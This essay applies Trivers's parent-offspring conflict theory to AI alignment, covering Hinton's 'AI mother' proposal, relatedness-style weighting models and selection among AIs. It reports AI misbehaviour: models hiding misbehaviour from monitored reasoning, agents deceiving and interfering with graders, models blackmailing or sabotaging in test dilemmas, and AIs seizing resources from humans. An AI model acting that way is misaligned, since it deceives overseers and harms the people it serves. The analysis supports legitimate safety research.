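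None of these critics invokes Trivers, but his theory raises a further problem. Hanson distinguishes rivals that exist alongside us, which evolved creatures distrust, from descendants, which they indulge. A nursing calf is both, because it is its mother's descendant and competes with her other calves for what she can give. A mother that gave it all the milk it wanted would leave fewer descendants.

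So even if AIs are literally our offspring, selection would favour helping them only while the benefit to them exceeded the loss to our other descendants, including our children. Hanson partly concedes this when he lists doing little harm to other descendants among the marks of a good descendant. Giving everything to one offspring makes sense for a parent that has no other young and will have none later, but humans are not in that position.

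### Why children rarely look after their parents

Hanson's rule that evolved creatures indulge their descendants also gives AIs no reason to indulge humans, who would be their ancestors. If the rule holds, humans would favour AIs, and AIs would favour any AIs they went on to build.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make a similar point from natural history. Almost all birds and mammals care for their young, but the young later care for their parents in only a few species, and not even in all primates. This tends to happen where grown offspring stay with the family and help to rear their relatives. In our ancestors it depended on several conditions together: childhood was long and demanded a lot of care, living in large groups was an advantage, older children could do useful work, and old people could still mind the young and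 teach them what they knew. Keeping an ageing parent alive therefore often gave a person an evolutionary advantage, through their siblings or their own children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect none of this to hold for AI.

The arithmetic of relatedness leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a grown son can feed his ageing mother, but doing so means raising one fewer child of his own. If the food lets her rear two more of his full siblings, he gains 2 × 1/2 = 1 and loses 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, so selection favours feeding her. If she can no longer rear or help any relative, he loses 1/2 and gains nothing. An AI would have a comparable reason to look after humans for as long as it needed them, perhaps to run its power stations. Muehlhauser and Salamon worried about what happens once humans can offer nothing that machines could not produce better for themselves.

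Animals are imperfect evidence because no animal learned its behaviour from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI might pick up respect for parents from the text it trains on. They expect the AI's preferences to be linked to human ones, but in a strange and indirect way, and they think an AI with a distorted version of filial love could be worse than one with none. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, and humans ended up wanting things that merely used to go along with reproducing. An AI trained to love its parents might similarly end up keeping people alive against their will, or making one last generation comfortable while it took the rest of the universe. Whether careful training could do better depends on the methods used and has little to do with whether AIs are our descendants.

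### Hinton's reversal

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, would make AIs the parents and humans the children. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any intelligent agent will soon want to stay alive and gain more control, so humans cannot dominate AIs that are much smarter than they are. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". Hinton said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," and argued that developers should therefore give AIs something like maternal instincts.

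Hinton had held this view for only a few months by December 2025, as he told Zhao (2025), but he has kept to it. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him explaining that we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". He repeated the idea at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, where, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he also compared AI to a tiger cub that grows up and eats its owners.

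The mother is a design goal, not a description of present systems. That same month, Hinton was saying that humans are "creating alien beings" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*), whereas Hanson says that AIs are not alien. In September, Hinton had said that today's AIs are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, not with our well-being.

TechCentral.ie complains that Hinton's proposal spreads because it sounds like a parable. Rogelberg describes it as giving AI the qualities of traditional femininity, which invites an objection about stereotypes. The femininity seems dispensable, since Trivers's argument covers any parent, of either sex, that invests in its young. A harder problem is that Hinton said he did not know how to do it technically, as Entrepreneur notes. The distortions that Yudkowsky and Soares fear in an AI's love for its parents could equally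 appear in its love for its children. Hinton has also said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, because that would be the quickest way to get things done.

### Does the baby control the mother?

Hinton gives an evolutionary explanation for why the arrangement works. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he said that evolution went to great lengths to give babies this control so that they would survive. He gave Zhao the example of a mother who cannot bear to hear her baby cry.

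Trivers would accept that mothers evolved to respond. A mother who ignored her baby's hunger lost a descendant, and the genes behind her indifference became rarer. The baby's cry influences her because her own reproduction depends on the baby. Likewise, the lamb that blackmails a ewe can do so only because she would lose offspring if it carried out its threat. Human distress would have no such influence on an AI unless someone had already made the AI care whether humans lived, which is what Hinton wants to bring about.

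Mothers have also evolved to refuse some of their children's demands. A mother gains by discounting exaggerated signals of need and by weaning one child in time to rear the next. Canaries that fostered unusually demanding chicks gave them little extra food. A baby therefore has influence, but not control, over a parent whose interests largely match its own, and that influence weakens where their interests differ.

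Hinton could fairly reply that engineers could build in a mother's response to need and leave out her refusal. But real mothers would then no longer be evidence that the design would work, because evolution never produced one without the other. Trivers's comparison also includes what the parent gives up, and this would change differently for an AI. A mother weans her calf partly because it learns to feed itself. We might never become independent of an AI that looked after us, but the resources we used might become increasingly valuable for the AI's other goals. If it weighed our welfare against those goals, it could eventually wean us, however strong its affection had been at the start.

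*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) presents a small technical version of this problem. Balogh thinks a network must be a child before it can be a mother, so one network raises another in a simple simulated world. People there get thirsty, and the child network can bring them water or earn rewards from a task of its own. Balogh first proves that if nothing in a network's goals or inputs depends on what happens to other people, relabelling which outcomes are harmful doesn't change what it learns, so its concern for others has to come from somewhere else.

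Balogh then compares two ways of building in that concern. One is to scale down the value of harmful actions. If harm cuts an action's value to a fifth, the network will still choose a harmful action that was worth more than five times as much as the harmless alternative. The other is a veto, which rules out harmful actions, however valuable, whenever an acceptable one exists. In one test, the water is poisoned and the network has two steps left. Serving the water would poison someone, and turning to its own task would leave it too late to help, so the veto leaves only replacing the water.

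Networks with a protected veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, even after the mother network was gone and the rewards for ignoring people had grown. These tests are far simpler than the case of superintelligence. The simulated world has 27 kinds of situation, its designer fixed in advance what counts as harm, and Balogh did not test a child network more capable than its mother. The veto also holds because the child network cannot alter it. Hinton expects most AI mothers to keep their maternal instinct even if they could remove it, because they would not want us to die. Balogh has no general result on whether a network that could remove its veto would keep it.

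## Which parts of the theory carry over to AI, and where does it break down?

Writing about AI rarely cites Trivers's 1974 paper, and none of it seems to apply the paper in detail. The most explicit link is in *Robert Trivers*, an unsigned encyclopedia entry in the You On AI Field Guide. It pairs parent-offspring conflict with the "inner alignment problem", the risk that parts of a trained system pursue goals that matched the developers' goal only under training conditions. But the entry's argument relies on Trivers's later work on conflict among genes within one body, so it compares an AI to a genome rather than a child. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites Trivers's 1971 paper on reciprocity instead.

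The comparison is more often implicit. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) considers how parents use their power to give or withhold even basic needs, and asks what taking that problem seriously would mean for AI. *Lennonism and why we love our parents*, a blog post, proposes making AIs love their creators because, it argues, love is the only proven system in which offspring "don't attempt to take resources from their parents to fuel their own expansion". Trivers expected offspring to attempt this, even a healthy calf with a good mother.

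### Matching the parts

Compute, the processor time needed to train and run a model, fits Trivers's definition of parental investment well, because chips that a company uses for one model can't serve another at the same time. The same is true of the hours its staff spend checking that model's behaviour. Training data fits badly, because a company can copy a dataset for a second model without taking it from the first. Under this definition, the data would not be a source of conflict.

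Parental moulding corresponds to training, since developers shape a model to serve their own ends or their customers'. But Trivers's child resists because natural selection gave it interests before its parents began to mould it. A network that starts from random numbers has no interests for training to override. It could resist only if an early stage of training gave it goals and a later stage tried to change them.

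The closest thing to begging is what an AI reports about itself, such as whether it has finished a task or needs more computing time. It may have information that its developers lack, as a calf does about its hunger. One explanation for honest begging is that begging harms the beggar, but You On AI Field Guide notes that a language model loses nothing by producing confident text, whether true or false. Penalties can make the signal less reliable. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

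Unlike animal parents, AI developers can look inside their offspring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that a team at the AI company Anthropic is putting more effort into reading models' internal activity because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Their written reasoning may therefore become a poorer guide to what they are doing.

### A weight in place of relatedness

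Relatedness is harder to replace. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adapts Hamilton's rule to groups of machines by counting completed tasks instead of offspring and defining relatedness by the machines' tasks and goals. A similar measure could replace relatedness between an AI and the people around it. Let w be the weight the AI gives a cost to humans relative to an equal gain as measured by its own goals, ranging from 0 if it ignores the cost to 1 if it counts the cost in full.

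The invented caribou numbers can be reused with compute in place of milk. An AI that uses x units gains B = 4√x by its own goals and imposes a cost C = x on humans. Suppose for now that humans value the AI's work as much as it does. They then do best at x = 4, like the mother caribou. If the AI gives the human cost a weight of w, it does best where 4√x − wx is greatest. This happens when 2/√x = w, so the AI prefers x = 4/w².

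| Weight w | AI's preferred x | Result for humans (B − C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | about 4.9 | about 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 400 | −320 |
| 0 | no limit | falls without limit |

On this curve, a small shortfall in w hardly matters. When w is 0.9, humans lose about 1% of the best possible result. At 0.5, the figure for a calf with full siblings, they gain nothing, and below that they would be better off without the AI. A different curve would give different numbers, and no one has measured w for a real system.

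An AI can share a goal with humans without counting what they lose when it pursues that goal. It might want a cure for malaria as much as we do and still give no weight to the electricity that hospitals go without while it searches. Its w for that loss would be 0, and wanting the cure would only lead it to use more electricity. Partial overlap in goals therefore restrains an AI only as far as the shared goals include avoiding losses to humans.

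It is also generous to assume that humans value the AI's work in full. A mother caribou gains from her calf's survival because the calf is her offspring, but people have no such stake in what an AI happens to want. If they valued its gains at half, their best x would drop from 4 to 1. With w at 0.5, the disputed range would then run from 1 to 16 instead of 4 to 16.

### Where the match fails

Sexual reproduction sets a calf's relatedness to a full sibling at 1/2, and neither mother nor calf can change it. Nothing fixes an AI's w in this way, so developers might train one model to a high w and the next to a low one, or get a w that varies with the situation. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) offers a framework in which selection sets the weights an AI gives to several objectives. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) warns that advanced AIs may design descendants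 that have little in common with them after a single generation, so a high w in one system doesn't guarantee a high w in its successors. But this freedom also lets developers aim for w = 1, which no calf with ordinary siblings reaches.

Conflict isn't inherent in training either, because developers choose what training rewards, whereas a mother can't choose what selection favours in her young. A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* compares training to artificial selection and adds that people who want helpful, self-sacrificing AIs can select for them.

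What developers reward may not be what they want. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 capabilities test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort working out how their grader operated, deceiving it or interfering with it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The goals of many agents diverged from OpenAI's goal of finding out what they could do, but explaining this doesn't require siblings or differences in relatedness.

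Siblings have no clear counterpart in AI. Identical copies of an AI are more like clones. Cloned calves would have no conflict with their mother, because all she gives up by investing in one is other calves genetically identical to it. But a thousand copies of an AI could agree completely and still disagree with humans, who have other uses for land, electricity and compute. If we count human children as the siblings instead, the AI has no inherited stake in them. A single AI with no copies or successors could also compete with people for resources, whereas Trivers's conflict disappears when there is only ever one calf.

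The balance of strength is also different. Young animals are weaker than their parents for most of the period of conflict, and they usually end up feeding themselves. In many models of animal families, the outcome lies between the two optima because each side can make the other somewhat worse off. An AI much more capable than its makers might have no need to compromise. In the illustration, an AI with w = 0.5 would then take 16 units, and humans would have to rely on w alone. A commenter on *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI* argues that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a badly raised child, could do without people once it had a self-sufficient robot economy.

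### Can an AI have an upbringing?

Proposals to raise AIs well assume that an upbringing affects a machine roughly as it affects a child. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized this assumption in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title refers to a science-fiction plot in which a captain pries off the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids and takes it to his own ship, where it still works. Yudkowsky argues that kind parenting is like that lever because it acts on machinery that natural selection built into children, and that we overlook this machinery because it is always there, while parenting varies.

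Yudkowsky argues that building an AI that is always kind would be easier than building one that becomes kind if its parents are loving, so a programmer who can't do the first certainly can't do the second. In biology, an animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it must also sense the cold. Returning kindness for kindness is also a conditional response. Children also do more than absorb what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages develop a language with full grammar, which none of the adults taught them.

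This argument is most convincing for the kind of AI Yudkowsky was discussing, in which programmers would have to write such responses into the code. Language models instead learn from vast amounts of human writing. Mossakowski and Grass liken a model's architecture and its initial training on text to the structure a child is born with. If that is right, some of the machinery may already be in place when the upbringing starts.

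Recent experiments at Anthropic give this some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

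The most efficient training used examples quite unlike the test. In them, a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice, and training on them reached the same rate of about 1% with one twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the answers also mattered. The rate was 19% without the final preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and its rate of blackmail dropped from 65% to 19%.

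The training worked in situations very different from those it covered, so it must have had some real effect on the models. Yet the results also fit Yudkowsky's main point, that the effect of an upbringing depends on what is already in the one being raised. Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved largely because they fell back on what they had learned from the text they were first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved considerably worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

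Other models have responded less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar method, in which researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its final training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in settings that resembled those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. Lindsey cautions that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

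So training can work like an upbringing, but not reliably. None of these experiments tests Trivers's mechanism, because the researchers did not vary anything that could stand in for relatedness. If a model still behaves badly after training, it may have learned too little, and we need not assume that it has interests to defend.

### Could selection among AIs recreate the conflict?

If AIs compete to be copied, selection could give them interests that no developer chose. Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), expects competition to favour selfish AIs even if nobody intends it. He also argues that kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another over humans, who are not their close kin. Shared code would not be enough for this, because AIs would also have to help their own copies in ways that led to more copies.

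Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, agree that markets weed out unsuccessful AIs, but they don't think this must produce selfish ones. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in success, and these can take very different forms. Computer viruses undergo a kind of selection even though people often design them and they may not mutate. Empires spread at one another's expense without having offspring. Conclusions drawn from animals may not hold for such marginal cases, and AI could be one of them. At present, markets may even select against selfishness. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that companies rush to fix chatbots that harm users, because customers want safe and friendly ones.

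Lo and Zhao turn the disagreement into a mathematical model in which each AI either spends everything it earns on making more copies of itself or gives up a fraction c of its earnings to help humans. They show that needing humans isn't enough to make AIs helpful. If helping makes humanity richer and every line of AIs benefits equally, only the helpful line gives up earnings, while its competitors share the gain.

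Helpfulness spreads only if humans reward the right AIs. Suppose they reward a helpful AI with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. Their accuracy is then r = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. If full helpfulness loses an AI a fraction c of its normal earnings, and a reward is worth a fraction B of them, selection favours full helpfulness when rB ≥ c. Lo and Zhao note that this resembles Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. If people reward the helpful AI three times in four, r is 1/2, so an AI that loses 10% of its earnings by helping needs a reward of at least 20%.

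Some helpfulness can survive even without regular rewards, as insurance against failure. Copies of one AI share software and hardware, so a single failure can bring them all down, and humans may choose to restore the ones that helped them. Suppose that failures hit 2% of AI generations (each one cycle of training and deployment) and that helping carries a 10% selective disadvantage. If humans judge perfectly which AIs helped and the AIs can't restore themselves, selection favours helping a fifth of the time. That falls to zero if humans judge correctly less than about 86% of the time or, even with perfect judgement, if the AIs' own capacity for recovery is more than about a fifth of what humans can provide.

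Both conditions could weaken over time. AIs may get better at recovering without us. Checking which AIs deserve help takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so people have a reason to leave it to others. Harsh penalties don't solve this, because when humans judge imperfectly, selection can favour AIs that only look helpful or that evade control. Even if the AI population keeps helping, it may not help enough for humanity to survive.

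Selection could therefore set AIs against humans, but the conflict would differ from the one Trivers described. In this model, r falls as soon as people stop checking, whereas a calf's relatedness to its siblings stays the same however closely its mother watches. Lo and Zhao connect their model to the biology of mutualism, in which two species help each other for as long as both benefit.

Trivers's theory might fit relations between AIs better than relations between humans and AIs. An AI that designed several successors and divided its compute among them would be investing in them as a parent does. But under the theory, exact copies would have no grounds for conflict, and successors built to a new design would have no fixed relatedness for calculating how much they should disagree.
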